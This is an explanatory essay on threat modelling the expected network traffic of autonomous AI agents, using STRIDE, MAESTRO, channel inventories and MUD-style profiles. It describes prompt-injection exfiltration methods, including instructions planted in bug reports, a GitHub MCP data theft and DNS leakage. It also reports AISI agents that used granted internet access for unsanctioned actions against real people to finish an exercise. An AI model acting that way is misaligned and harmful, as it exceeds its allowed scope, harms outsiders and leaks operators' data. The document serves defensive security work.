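# Threat modelling the expected network behaviour of autonomous AI agents

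## Background: agents, threat models and network traffic

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it call tools, run code and act over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to fix bugs, answer customers, search the web and maintain servers, and nearly all of this work involves communicating with other computers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes such systems as pursuing underspecified objectives and making long-term plans. The operator supplies a goal and the agent picks the steps, some of which open network connections that nobody chose beforehand. Threat modelling an agent's network behaviour means working out in advance which connections to expect and what could go wrong with them.

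For example, a software company might run an agent that fixes bugs. Customers file reports in an issue tracker. The agent picks up a report, reads the company's private source code, writes a fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) for a developer to review. The model runs on its vendor's servers. The code, the tests and the agent's command line are in a container, an isolated environment in the company's cloud account.

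### How a tool call becomes a network connection

Suppose the fix needs a date-handling library that the container lacks. The harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls, sends the model the conversation so far. The model returns structured text containing the name of a tool (the command line) and an argument (a command to install the library). *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the text and starts the package installer as a new process.

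The installer has the name of a package registry, such as `pypi.org` for Python's public one, but networks route traffic by numerical address. It therefore queries a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the address. This lookup can itself carry data out, even if a firewall blocks every later step. A resolver that lacks the answer passes the name to the servers responsible for that domain, so the domain's owner can collect data that a program has written into the hostnames it looks up under that domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers for this reason.

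Next the installer connects to the address and begins a TLS (Transport Layer Security, the encryption protocol used by HTTPS) handshake. It sends the hostname it wants, usually unencrypted. The server presents a certificate that ties its key to that name, and the two sides agree on keys for encrypting what follows. Someone monitoring the connection can see the address, usually the hostname, the timing and the volume of data, but not the contents.

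The client then sends an HTTP request inside the encrypted connection. The request has a method such as GET (fetch) or POST (submit), a path, some headers and perhaps a body. Even a GET request can leak data, because the sender composes the path and headers. If the path ends in a stolen password, whoever runs the server receives the password. In the example, the registry returns a list of files on a second host, `files.pythonhosted.org`, and the client repeats the lookup, handshake and request for that host. If the package arrives as source code, installation may run a build script included with it, and that script can open its own connections.

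One line of model output has now led to traffic to at least two hosts that it did not name. The harness handled only the command. NVIDIA's red team, whose staff attack systems to find weaknesses, points out that once control passes to a subprocess, the application around the model can neither monitor nor control what the subprocess does. Some traffic starts outside the company's network. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a web search that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. With such a search, the bug-fixing company would see only its usual connection to the model vendor.

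Egress is traffic that leaves an environment. Engineers restrict it with an enforcement point, a component outside the agent's control that permits or refuses the traffic. This can be a firewall or a proxy, which receives requests from programs inside the environment and makes the connections on their behalf if its rules permit. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* describes a design in which a coding agent can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy restricts the domains a process can connect to and handles the user's confirmation of new ones. Enforcement points often use an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuse everything else, which is called default-deny. For the bug-fixing agent, the list might include the model vendor, the code host, the issue tracker and the registry. Whoever writes the list also has to know about the registry's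 second host, or the installation fails.

### Threat modelling

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong with it, and what its owners do about it. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) bases the work on four questions that he refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" Shostack advises against the common change to what the team is building, because it encourages people to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, when it is more useful to analyse the part now changing. The second question is what can go wrong. The third is what the team will do about it, which can mean fixing the problem, accepting the risk, transferring it or dropping the feature. The last is whether the team did a good job, or a "good enough job" in the wording of *What is threat modeling?*, a section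 of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which was written by a group of practitioners.

Teams commonly answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) lists its elements as processes, data stores, the flows between them, and the external entities that interact with the system. Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison adds trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. In the bug-fixing agent's diagram, one such boundary lies between the customer's report and the agent that reads it. Another surrounds the container, and every arrow leaving it is egress. A diagram with those arrows labelled contains much of what a firewall administrator needs. Shostack cautions that diagrams are optional and that people do good work with other kinds of sketch.

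Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed for all Microsoft products in *The threats to our products*. Microsoft's trainers had at first asked people to look at a diagram and brainstorm. According to Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007), brainstorming worked a lot better with some structure. The chart pairs each threat with the property it violates, such as authentication for spoofing and integrity for tampering. The team goes through the diagram element by element and considers which categories apply. The meanings below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* and the longer definitions in its *Threat Modeling Tool threats*.

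| Category | Meaning | Example with the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker publishes a package whose name differs by one letter from the library the agent wants. |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A malicious package rewrites a test so that broken code passes. |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The agent commits code under a developer's account, and the logs cannot show which of them did it. |
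| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | The agent pastes an access key into a comment that customers can read. |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | The agent retries a failed download in a loop until the registry blocks the whole company. |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A customer with no access to the code writes a report that gets the agent to change the release script. |

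Only some of these examples involve an attacker, which fits the original paper, where Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. The broad definition matters for agents because their unexpected traffic has at least three distinct causes.

### Three causes of unexpected traffic

An attacker can steer the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this works because the operator's instructions and the text of a web page or email end up in one sequence of tokens (the units of text a model processes), and models cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. For example, an attacker could end a bug report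 with a request to post the contents of a configuration file to a web address. According to a vendor-written article in SC Media, most well-known cases are still demonstrations by researchers. The article also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

The agent can also choose the traffic itself, without any outsider's involvement, as a means to its goal. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case at the institute in July 2026. AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a security exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent used that access for unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 19 actions in all. According to AISI, the agents took these actions to complete the exercise.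 The conditions were unusual, since AISI had asked for the models' misuse filters to be off and some of the task prompts were faulty. Even so, the case shows that agents given access for one purpose may use it for another.

Ordinary software is probably the most common cause. Programs check for updates, send usage statistics to their makers (telemetry) and download other components they depend on. An agent that runs a test suite triggers all of this without any decision by the model. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg called one version of this "trust abuse", giving the example of code from a trusted vendor that sends a user's profile back to the vendor without confirmation. Agents increase this traffic because they install and run so much software, often without any developer at the company having looked at it. Malicious packages are harder to classify. An attacker is behind them, but their traffic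 reaches the network by the same route as telemetry, and the attacker doesn't need to influence the model.

A connection from the container to an unfamiliar host might be a theft in progress, an agent looking for documentation, or a test library reporting its version number, and the three can look identical at the firewall. The first calls for an investigation, the second for a narrower task or tool, and the third for a line in a settings file. Telling them apart requires information that isn't in the packets, such as which process opened the connection, what the agent had just read, and whether anyone had expected a connection to that host.

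### The lethal trifecta

Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent with all three is open to exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of a system, because an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content to have the agent collect private data and send it out. The bug-fixing agent has all three capabilities, since it reads private source code, reads whatever customers write, and connects to the internet.

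The first two are hard to take away from the agent, because it needs to read the code to fix it and customers' reports to know what to fix. SC Media's article argues more generally that the capabilities people want from agents tend to create the trifecta. That leaves outside communication, which a firewall can restrict even if the model has been fooled. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, likewise treats network policy as the most direct way to break the combination. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, describes a simple attack in which an injected instruction tells the agent to send the results of a database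 query to an outside web address. The attack succeeds silently if no rule restricts destinations.

The third element therefore concerns network traffic, but a list of hostnames is not enough to assess it. Willison notes that an API call, an image load or a link for the user to click can each carry data out. One of his cases involved a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call external tools. With that one tool, an agent could read a public issue written by an attacker, open private repositories and use a pull request to publish what it found. Every request went to GitHub, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the theft.

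The trifecta also models only data theft. AISI's agents needed no private data to approach strangers on the internet. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a broader reason to watch the network boundary, which is that most of the changes an agent can make in the world ultimately require an outbound request. The survey places only one paper in its category for egress control. Practice may be little better. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls as one of four recurring failures that the company's red team found in the exploitable agents it assessed over six months.

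### The claim that expected traffic must come first

A network profile is a written statement of which systems an agent should communicate with, how, why and with what data. Traffic that the profile does not cover is a departure, whatever its cause. Some security practitioners would treat the profile as one useful document among many. The stronger claim is that it is a prerequisite for writing tight rules, recognising departures and showing that an agent is contained. On this view, a rule is tight only relative to what the agent needs, traffic is abnormal only relative to a norm, and "contained" has no definite meaning until someone has defined the boundary.

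Official advice is broadly similar. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on agents on 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the guidance asks organisations to document, before deployment, what is inside and outside an agent's intended scope, and to consider the networks and services the agent can reach directly or indirectly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the results should determine which further controls the organisation needs. The NCSC recommends this order of work but does not say that the later steps fail without the first.

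Detecting abnormal behaviour may not always need a written profile, because software can learn what is normal from past runs. The *Balkanization* survey describes Agent-Sentry, which builds a baseline of legitimate actions this way. In benchmark tests it stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. Some departures are also obvious without any profile. AISI's staff discovered their incident because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network that looks suspicious almost anywhere. But the alert came on 28 July, and the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Much of it took place on GitHub, which a coding agent has ordinary reasons to visit.

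A deeper objection is that the statement may be impossible to write. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional defences assume people can model a system's behaviour in advance, and that this assumption fails for agents, which decide what to do as they go. Their proposal nonetheless keeps an agent's reach "off by default" and has a trusted authority grant narrow permissions for each task, specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose. These permissions contain most of what a network profile would, but each covers only one task.

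## Listing every channel through which an agent communicates

Tran and colleagues propose that an authority grant permissions for each task, whereas a conventional firewall applies one list of rules to all tasks. Whoever writes the permissions or the list has to know which channels the agent has. A channel is any route by which data enters or leaves the agent's environment, including routes that don't cross the company's firewall.

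It is best to start by listing the places where the agent's software runs, such as the container, the vendor's servers and the user's laptop, rather than hostnames, because each place has its own controls. For each place, the team goes through the kinds of channel below and writes an entry for every connection it finds. It then draws the results as a data-flow diagram, and only after that does it look for threats. Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for a research application called Claude Science, is a good model. It groups domains by whether the application itself, the code that the model writes, or the user's browser connects to them. The application's traffic goes through the company's proxy, the code's traffic goes through a separate filtering proxy, and the browser's traffic comes under the company's web-filtering policy. The application downloads its updates from `storage.googleapis.com`,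 but the code sandbox blocks that host as a common destination for moving data out, so a single list for the whole product would be wrong about one of them.

### Channels that exist before the agent starts

The connection to the model provider is the easiest channel to identify, and it often carries the most sensitive data, because the harness sends whatever the agent reads as part of the conversation. The developer chooses the destination. Developers can miss other destinations if they assume that each provider has only one. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration*, when customers of the coding agent Claude Code get the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, model traffic goes to that provider, but the agent's web-fetching tool still calls `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic's *Data usage* says this call checks the hostname against a blocklist. The setting that turns off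 all non-essential traffic does not affect it.

The tool's maker chooses where telemetry is sent, and inventories miss it because nobody at the company using the tool asked for it. Claude Code sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error logs to Sentry, a separate company, unless the customer turns each off. For customers who get the model through Amazon or Google, both are off by default. An inventory copied from one team may therefore be wrong for another team that uses the same tool. According to Anthropic, its desktop application also automatically adds a host to the agent's allowlist if product analytics is left on.

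Developers and users both add tool servers, including MCP servers. A local tool server is a separate process that opens its own connections, although people tend to think of a tool as a function. According to GitHub, the firewall for its Copilot coding agent covers only the processes the agent starts from its command line, not MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment. A team that built its inventory from that firewall's records would miss the connections made by both. What a tool server contacts in turn belongs in the assessment of each permitted destination.

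Agents running on cloud platforms can also communicate with the platform's metadata service. Ullrich's *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* (2026) explains that platforms typically offer this service at 169.254.169.254, where code on a virtual machine can retrieve facts about that machine. Some of these are harmless, such as its region, but the service can also supply credentials for the machine's cloud role. The cloud provider fixed the address, software libraries use it without instruction from the developer, and the traffic never reaches the company's firewall, so the channel appears in neither the configuration nor the logs that a team would normally check. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* describes a similar service in Amazon's AgentCore, a platform built for agents, where it supplies temporary credentials to the small virtual machines that run them.

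Teams often overlook shared writable storage because it looks like a disk. Although the developer chooses the storage, anything that can write to it can leave data for anything that can read it. AWS offers a "Sandbox" mode for running agents' code that still allows access to its S3 storage service. According to the blog haitmg.pl, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that code in this mode could also look up outside domain names. AWS regarded this as documented behaviour and recommended a different network mode with a DNS firewall. Recording that an agent runs in "Sandbox" mode is therefore no substitute for listing each channel the mode leaves open.

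Engineers tend to miss DNS because they regard it as infrastructure. The developer or the cloud platform chooses the resolver, but whoever composes a hostname determines which servers eventually receive the query. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a code environment that blocked ordinary outbound connections but still leaked conversation data through DNS lookups. OpenAI finished deploying a fix in February 2026.

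### Channels whose destinations emerge during a run

When an agent writes and runs code, the model determines the network destinations, which can differ from run to run. Reviewing the agent's source code won't reveal them, because the generated code doesn't exist yet. The entry for this channel can include at most the purpose of the connections and the set of hosts that serve that purpose.

When an agent installs a package, the developer configures the registry, the model names the package, and the package's author determines what else it downloads and what its build script contacts. Some of this traffic may be missing from proxy logs. For example, Claude Science can install packages from a company's internal mirror, but Anthropic warns that it contacts the mirror directly, so the logs will not show the traffic. The allowlist that GitHub recommends for Copilot is useful for checking whether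 an inventory is complete. It covers operating system repositories, container registries, programming language registries, and the certificate authorities that software contacts to validate certificates.

If the agent has a browser, each page that the model or the user opens can also load scripts, images and trackers chosen by the page's author, so an inventory that lists only the page will miss many hosts. Links and images in the agent's output create a related channel. The model writes the address, perhaps on an attacker's instructions, and the reader's browser requests it from the reader's own machine, where the container's firewall has no effect. Claude Science's interactive previews, for example, load display libraries from public hosts such as `cdn.jsdelivr.net` in the user's browser. Sign-in can work the same way. The documentation for Kiro, another coding agent, warns that sign-in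 opens the default browser and bypasses the command-line tool's proxy settings.

When an agent sends an email or message, the model or the person whose request it is carrying out chooses the recipient, but the firewall detects only a connection to the service provider. Teams tend to record only the provider, but the entry should also state who may receive messages.

Agents can also send work to other agents. A developer may configure the other agent in advance, or the first agent may discover it while running. If the agent discovers it, a third party's description of its own services influences the choice. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, one agent sends another a message with a task number. Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* explains that the second agent can stream back progress and the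 first can send further messages under the same number. An inventory that records only a single request would miss much of this communication.

Inbound connections get left out because discussion is usually about outbound traffic. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes modern agents as running in a loop, waiting for events to respond to, and an outside system often supplies the event. Some vendors' services also need inbound access. For example, a company with its own GitHub server behind a firewall has to admit Anthropic's address ranges if it wants Anthropic's machines to clone repositories and post review comments. An outsider can also reach the agent through a connection the agent opens itself. In the threat model of *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to write something, such as a product review,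 in a place that the agent later reads. Each entry in the list should therefore record who starts an exchange separately from whose content arrives through it.

### What an entry contains

Vendors' pages mostly give a destination and a purpose for each connection. A network profile also needs to describe what passes through the connection, because the same connection can be harmless or serious depending on what it carries.

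The destination should be as narrow as the enforcement point can handle. In GitHub's firewall, for instance, a rule for a domain also permits its subdomains, while a rule for a web address can restrict the agent to one path and everything below it. The entry then gives the protocol and the operation, since permission to read a repository is very different from permission to change it. It names the credential, because a token for one repository limits the damage from a mistake more than a company-wide token does. The expected volume can be a rough range, as long as a two-gigabyte upload would stand out. The entry also needs an owner, a person or team who can say whether the connection is still necessary.

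The data sent should have its own field. Tran and colleagues point out that a rule about destinations stops an agent from contacting forbidden ones but not from sending too much to a permitted one. Their example is medical information, which is appropriate in a health application but violates privacy when sent to a restaurant-booking service. The purpose must be specific for the same reason. "Development" would justify almost anything, whereas "download packages that the tests need" rules out an upload.

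Security teams are less used to recording the data a system receives than the data it sends, but for agents the two matter about equally. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that tool outputs flow back into an agent's planning as if they were authoritative, although they come from the least trusted source. Describing received data as "customer's text" rather than "JSON" alerts the reader to this risk.

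### The bug-fixing agent's inventory

Suppose the software company hosts its code on GitHub, gets its model from Anthropic and hosts its own issue tracker. The container in the middle of the diagram holds the harness and a command line, where Git, the package installer and the tests run. The harness and the command line both work on a local copy of the repository. The container is surrounded by the issue tracker, Anthropic, GitHub, the Python registry and three parts of the company's cloud account: the resolver, the metadata service and a storage bucket for logs.

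A run begins when the tracker notifies the harness of a new report. The harness fetches the report, sends it to the model, and turns the model's replies into commands. Git copies the repository into the container, the installer downloads packages, and the tests run. The harness saves the test logs to the bucket. Git then pushes a new branch, and the harness opens a pull request, which a developer reads in a browser. The diagram already has trust boundaries around the container and between customers' reports and the agent. It needs two more, one between the harness and the commands it starts, since packages bring third-party code into the container, and one between the pull request and the developer who might merge it.

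Ordinary diagrams distinguish the movement of data from the control of a program. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that the two are unavoidably intertwined in an agent, because instructions are a form of data and data often contains instructions. Josh Beck of the software company SAS suggests marking in red any tool whose description includes instructions for the model, as opposed to tools that need only a name and parameters. This marking is useful but incomplete, because his example of a tool without instructions is one that lists emails, an obvious place to hide a prompt injection. In the bug-fixing agent's diagram, the arrows that bring in reports and packages most need marking.

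The table gives the inventory, with invented figures for volume.

| No. | Destination and protocol | Operation and purpose | Data sent / received | Credential | Started by | Volume per run | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness, HTTPS (inbound) | Announce a new report | Acknowledgement / report number | Signing secret | Tracker | 1 request | Support |
| 2 | `issues.example.com`, HTTPS | Read the report; post a fixed status message | Status / customer's text and attachments | Tracker token | Harness | Under 20 requests | Support |
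| 3 | `api.anthropic.com`, HTTPS | Get the model's next step | Report, source code, command output / model output | API key | Harness | Up to 200 requests | AI platform |
| 4 | `github.com`, HTTPS | Clone the repository; push one new branch | Commits / source code | Token for one repository | Git | 1 clone, up to 5 pushes | Development |
| 5 | `api.github.com`, HTTPS | Open a pull request | Title and description / request number | Token for one repository | Harness | 1 to 3 requests | Development |
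| 6 | `pypi.org`, HTTPS | Find packages that the tests need | Package names / lists of files | None | Installer | Up to 100 requests | Development |
| 7 | `files.pythonhosted.org`, HTTPS | Download those packages | File paths / third-party code | None | Installer | Up to 300 MB | Development |
| 8 | Company resolver, DNS | Look up the hosts in this table | Hostnames / addresses | None | Any process | Up to 500 lookups | Network |
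| 9 | `169.254.169.254`, HTTP | Get access to the log bucket | Role name / temporary credentials | None | Harness | 1 or 2 requests | Cloud |
| 10 | Log bucket, HTTPS | Save test logs | Logs / confirmation | Temporary credentials for one bucket | Harness | Up to 50 MB | Cloud |

The table has no rows for telemetry, a browser, email or contact with other agents, because the company has turned telemetry off and given this agent none of the others. The company should record those decisions beside the table so that later readers don't mistake them for oversights. The table also omits the developer's browser, because a link in the pull request would open from the developer's laptop, under that laptop's controls.

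### Applying STRIDE to two entries

The customer who wrote a bug report (entry 2) could be using someone else's account, which is spoofing. The customer could also tamper with the report by editing it after a support worker has approved it but before the agent reads it. If the tracker keeps no history, the customer can deny having written the text that misled the agent. Each report starts a run, so a flood of them would exhaust the budget for model calls. Information could leak through the agent's replies, which customers can read, so the entry permits only a fixed status message, such as "fix under review". Elevation of privilege is the hardest to deal with, because the report can cause the agent to do things that the customer has no permission to do, and the agent can't do its job without reading it.

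The main threats at the metadata address (entry 9) are spoofing, information disclosure and elevation of privilege. Any process in the container, including a build script from a package, can send the same request as the harness, and the service cannot distinguish between them. The information disclosed is the credentials that the service returns. How much privilege an attacker gains depends on the cloud role. For example, if the role could also read the production database, so could the author of a malicious package. The company therefore limits the role to one bucket. Repudiation is a smaller concern, although the cloud logs would probably record the role and not the process that used it. Tampering and denial of service add little risk because the harness only reads from the service.

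Prompt injection fits several STRIDE categories. It appears above under elevation of privilege, but it could also count as tampering with the agent's instructions, or as spoofing, since the agent takes the customer's words for the operator's. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, and it uses models that can read images to find threats in data-flow diagrams automatically. The method still starts from an existing diagram, so it can't be expected to find a channel that the diagram omits.

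### What MAESTRO adds

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes a more extensive revision. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but objects that it handles autonomous behaviour poorly and does not explicitly cover how several agents affect one another. Huang's proposed replacement, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container infrastructure and uses it to corrupt the agent's stored data, which poisons the next update of the model. The Cloud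 Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers in three domains.

The layers are mainly useful as a reminder of where to look when making an inventory. A person who thinks of the bug-fixing agent as a model with some tools will list the tracker, GitHub and the model vendor. Checking the deployment layer adds the resolver and the metadata address, and checking the observability layer adds telemetry and the log bucket.

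Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built the MAESTRO framework into a tool that scans source code. In a representative agent with five tools, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and 9 threats. One critical finding was that the agent put its OpenAI key into the headers of requests to an external endpoint. An agent that uses OpenAI's models has to send its key to OpenAI, but sending it anywhere else would be a leak. A list of expected communications would show whether the endpoint was the intended one, but the scan worked from the code. Leath and Huang add that scanning code works best for the framework's first three layers and that the others will require information from running systems. Several of the channels that inventories miss are in those other layers.

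They also report that threat models go out of date as developers add tools and plugins. They address this by comparing the threats before and after each proposed code change and showing developers the difference. The same approach could keep an inventory current, with a rule that any change adding a tool must also add or amend an entry.

### Whether published threat models require a list

Most published threat models in this area describe kinds of attack, some of which are directly relevant to an inventory of channels. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four agent communication protocols: MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. It identifies twelve risks and scores each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from one to three. One risk is weak control over what agents exchange. Another is that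 tools from different MCP servers can have the same or similar names, so an agent may run a tool from the wrong provider. An inventory could then list the right server while the data went to another. But the study covers protocols, which have no particular destinations to list.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) models a specific system, an agent that monitors a network. It assigns the agent's modules to MAESTRO's layers and demonstrates two attacks, one that replays traffic to overload the agent and one that alters the log file it uses as memory. The guides from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, likewise start from threats. *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* contains a reference threat model, and the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the first guide's list of threats to systems with several agents.

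Huang's first step, which includes defining the agent's "capabilities, goals, and interactions", comes closest to requiring a list of channels. An analyst could satisfy it with a table like the one above or with just the words "uses GitHub". MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, which promises a usable threat model in 30 minutes, has steps for business context, layers, trust boundaries, threats and mitigations, but none for expected destinations. Vendors list those destinations on pages for firewall administrators, which give hosts and purposes but little about threats.

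Security teams have evidently found many threats without a list of expected communications, which is evidence against calling the list a prerequisite for threat modelling in general. The OpenAI key example supports the narrower claim that, without a list, an analyst can see that a flow is sensitive but may not be able to tell whether it is expected.

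## Working out the profile: declared, observed or derived from code

A company can fill in a table like the bug-fixing agent's by asking whoever made each component, by watching the agent run, or by reading the code. These approaches find different connections and lead to different mistakes. Engineers have worked on the same problem for connected devices, such as cameras and light bulbs, since the late 2010s. They have a standard format for a device's profile and several studies of how to fill it in.

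### The standard for connected devices

The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) is an internet standard that lets a device's maker declare what network access the device needs. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) starts from the idea that a device with one purpose needs only a few kinds of communication. Its example is a light bulb that people control through a rendezvous service, a server that a phone app can also reach. The bulb has to contact that service, but it has no reason to contact a news site, a printer or the refrigerator. A network can therefore block everything except that service without stopping the bulb from working.

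When the bulb joins a network, it sends a web address called the MUD URL, for example in its request for a network address or inside a certificate. The nearest switch forwards this URL to the MUD manager, a program that the network's owner runs. The manager downloads the description file, usually from the manufacturer's web server, and checks its signature. It may also look up the listed hosts in a reputation service and ask an administrator for approval. It then translates the file into access rules for that network and installs them on the switch. The rules are removed when the bulb disconnects.

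The translation step is needed because a manufacturer doesn't know the layout of its customers' networks. The file can name a cloud server directly, but for local traffic it uses classes such as "same-manufacturer" or "my-controller", and the manager fills in the addresses. The manager denies anything the file does not permit, except local name lookups and clock synchronisation.

The specification includes a sample file for a light bulb. One of its entries covers traffic from the bulb to its cloud service:

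| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `dst-dnsname` | `test.example.com` | The only permitted destination |
| `protocol` | 6 | TCP, the protocol underneath HTTPS |
| `destination-port` | 443 | The usual port for HTTPS |
| `direction-initiated` | `from-device` | The bulb has to open the connection |
| `forwarding` | `accept` | The switch lets matching packets through |

A second entry allows the server's replies. Neither entry has a field for the data sent, the credential or the expected volume, all of which an agent's network profile needs. This matters little for a light bulb, because it has little to send and its maker's server has one obvious use. Permission to contact GitHub is much less informative about what an agent will do.

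Lear and colleagues say the standard is not intended for general-purpose computers, whose manufacturers cannot foresee a specific pattern of communication, or for devices that have few uses but communicate very broadly. An agent with a command line closely resembles a general-purpose computer, which is the main objection to writing profiles for agents at all. The rest of this section covers agents whose tasks are narrow enough to make a profile worth attempting.

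### Profiles declared by the maker

A manufacturer knows best which servers its product is supposed to contact, but may have no reason to publish the list. Lear and colleagues concede that developers would have little incentive to describe a device unless networks refused to admit it without a description. Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026), in *From Source Code to Network Profile*, report that adoption of MUD is still limited seven years after the standard appeared. One reason they give is that no single person at a large manufacturer knows all of a device's expected network behaviour. The firmware, cloud and network teams each know part of it, and each new software version can change it.

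An agent's maker is harder to identify than a device's. One company supplies the model, another may supply the harness, and third parties write many of the tools. The MUD standard uses "manufacturer" loosely, for whichever organisation takes responsibility for stating what the device is for, which can be the integrator that assembled it. For an agent, that organisation is normally the company that deploys it, since nobody else knows the task. Component makers can still declare what network access their own parts need.

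*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes such declarations for MCP servers. Each server would come with a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and lists the capabilities it requires, using a fixed vocabulary modelled on Android permissions. A server that reads and writes files would declare those two capabilities, and one that fetches web pages would declare outgoing network access. A sandbox would block any capability the manifest doesn't list.

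The network capability does not name any hosts. Someone has to supply the exact address when the server starts, unless the server only ever contacts one API and the developer has already written the address into the manifest. Without the address, a reader learns very little from the declaration, because 83.1% of the 296 popular servers that Bühler and colleagues examined needed outgoing network access.

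A company deploying agents can go further, because it knows its own services. *Caging the Agents* describes a group of agents in which each role has its own list of allowed hosts. Research and development agents may contact the model vendor, GitHub's API and the project tracker Linear. Operations agents may contact the model vendor, Slack and Telegram. Even lists this short need maintenance, because the addresses behind a hostname change as providers move traffic between servers, and developers ask for temporary exceptions while they build something new.

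A declaration is also only as trustworthy as its author. According to Lear and colleagues, MUD mainly protects a device from others and offers less protection against a device that is itself a threat. An MCP server may well come from an attacker. Bühler and colleagues tested one that claimed to serve Google Maps but replaced the usual host with a numerical address, which its code assembled from character codes. The sandbox blocked the connection because the manifest, which described the harmless original, permitted only `maps.googleapis.com`. If the attacker had written the manifest, protection would have depended on a user noticing an odd address in a consent dialog.

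### Profiles from observed traffic

Observing a device's traffic needs no cooperation from its manufacturer. Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2018), in *Clear as MUD*, built the tool MUDgee because manufacturers had not yet published any MUD files. They recorded the traffic of 28 consumer devices for six months. MUDgee replays a recording through a software switch, matches each address to the name the device had looked up, identifies which side opened the connection, and turns each pattern into a rule.

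Of the 28 devices, 22 had fixed behaviour that a small set of rules could capture. A blood pressure monitor needed only four: two for name lookups and two for one server on one port. Some cameras were harder to profile. They used a protocol called STUN to set up direct video streams to the owner's phone, and the servers involved could direct a camera to almost any address or port. The profile therefore had to allow all internet traffic over UDP, the protocol that carries such streams, a rule that is accurate but too broad to offer much protection. The Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, contacted a news site because a user asked for news and a lighting company because the laboratory had one of its bulbs. Hamza and colleagues concluded that the manufacturer could not define the Echo's destinations in advance.

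The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published guidance on how to study a device in this way, *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of Internet of Things Devices* (Watrobski, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025). The report was finished in August 2025, after drafts in 2020 and 2022, and comes with an open-source tool, MUD-PD. According to Lotto and colleagues, MUD-PD combines captured traffic with context, such as the device's identity and the services it was using. That context helps whoever later decides whether a connection belongs in the profile.

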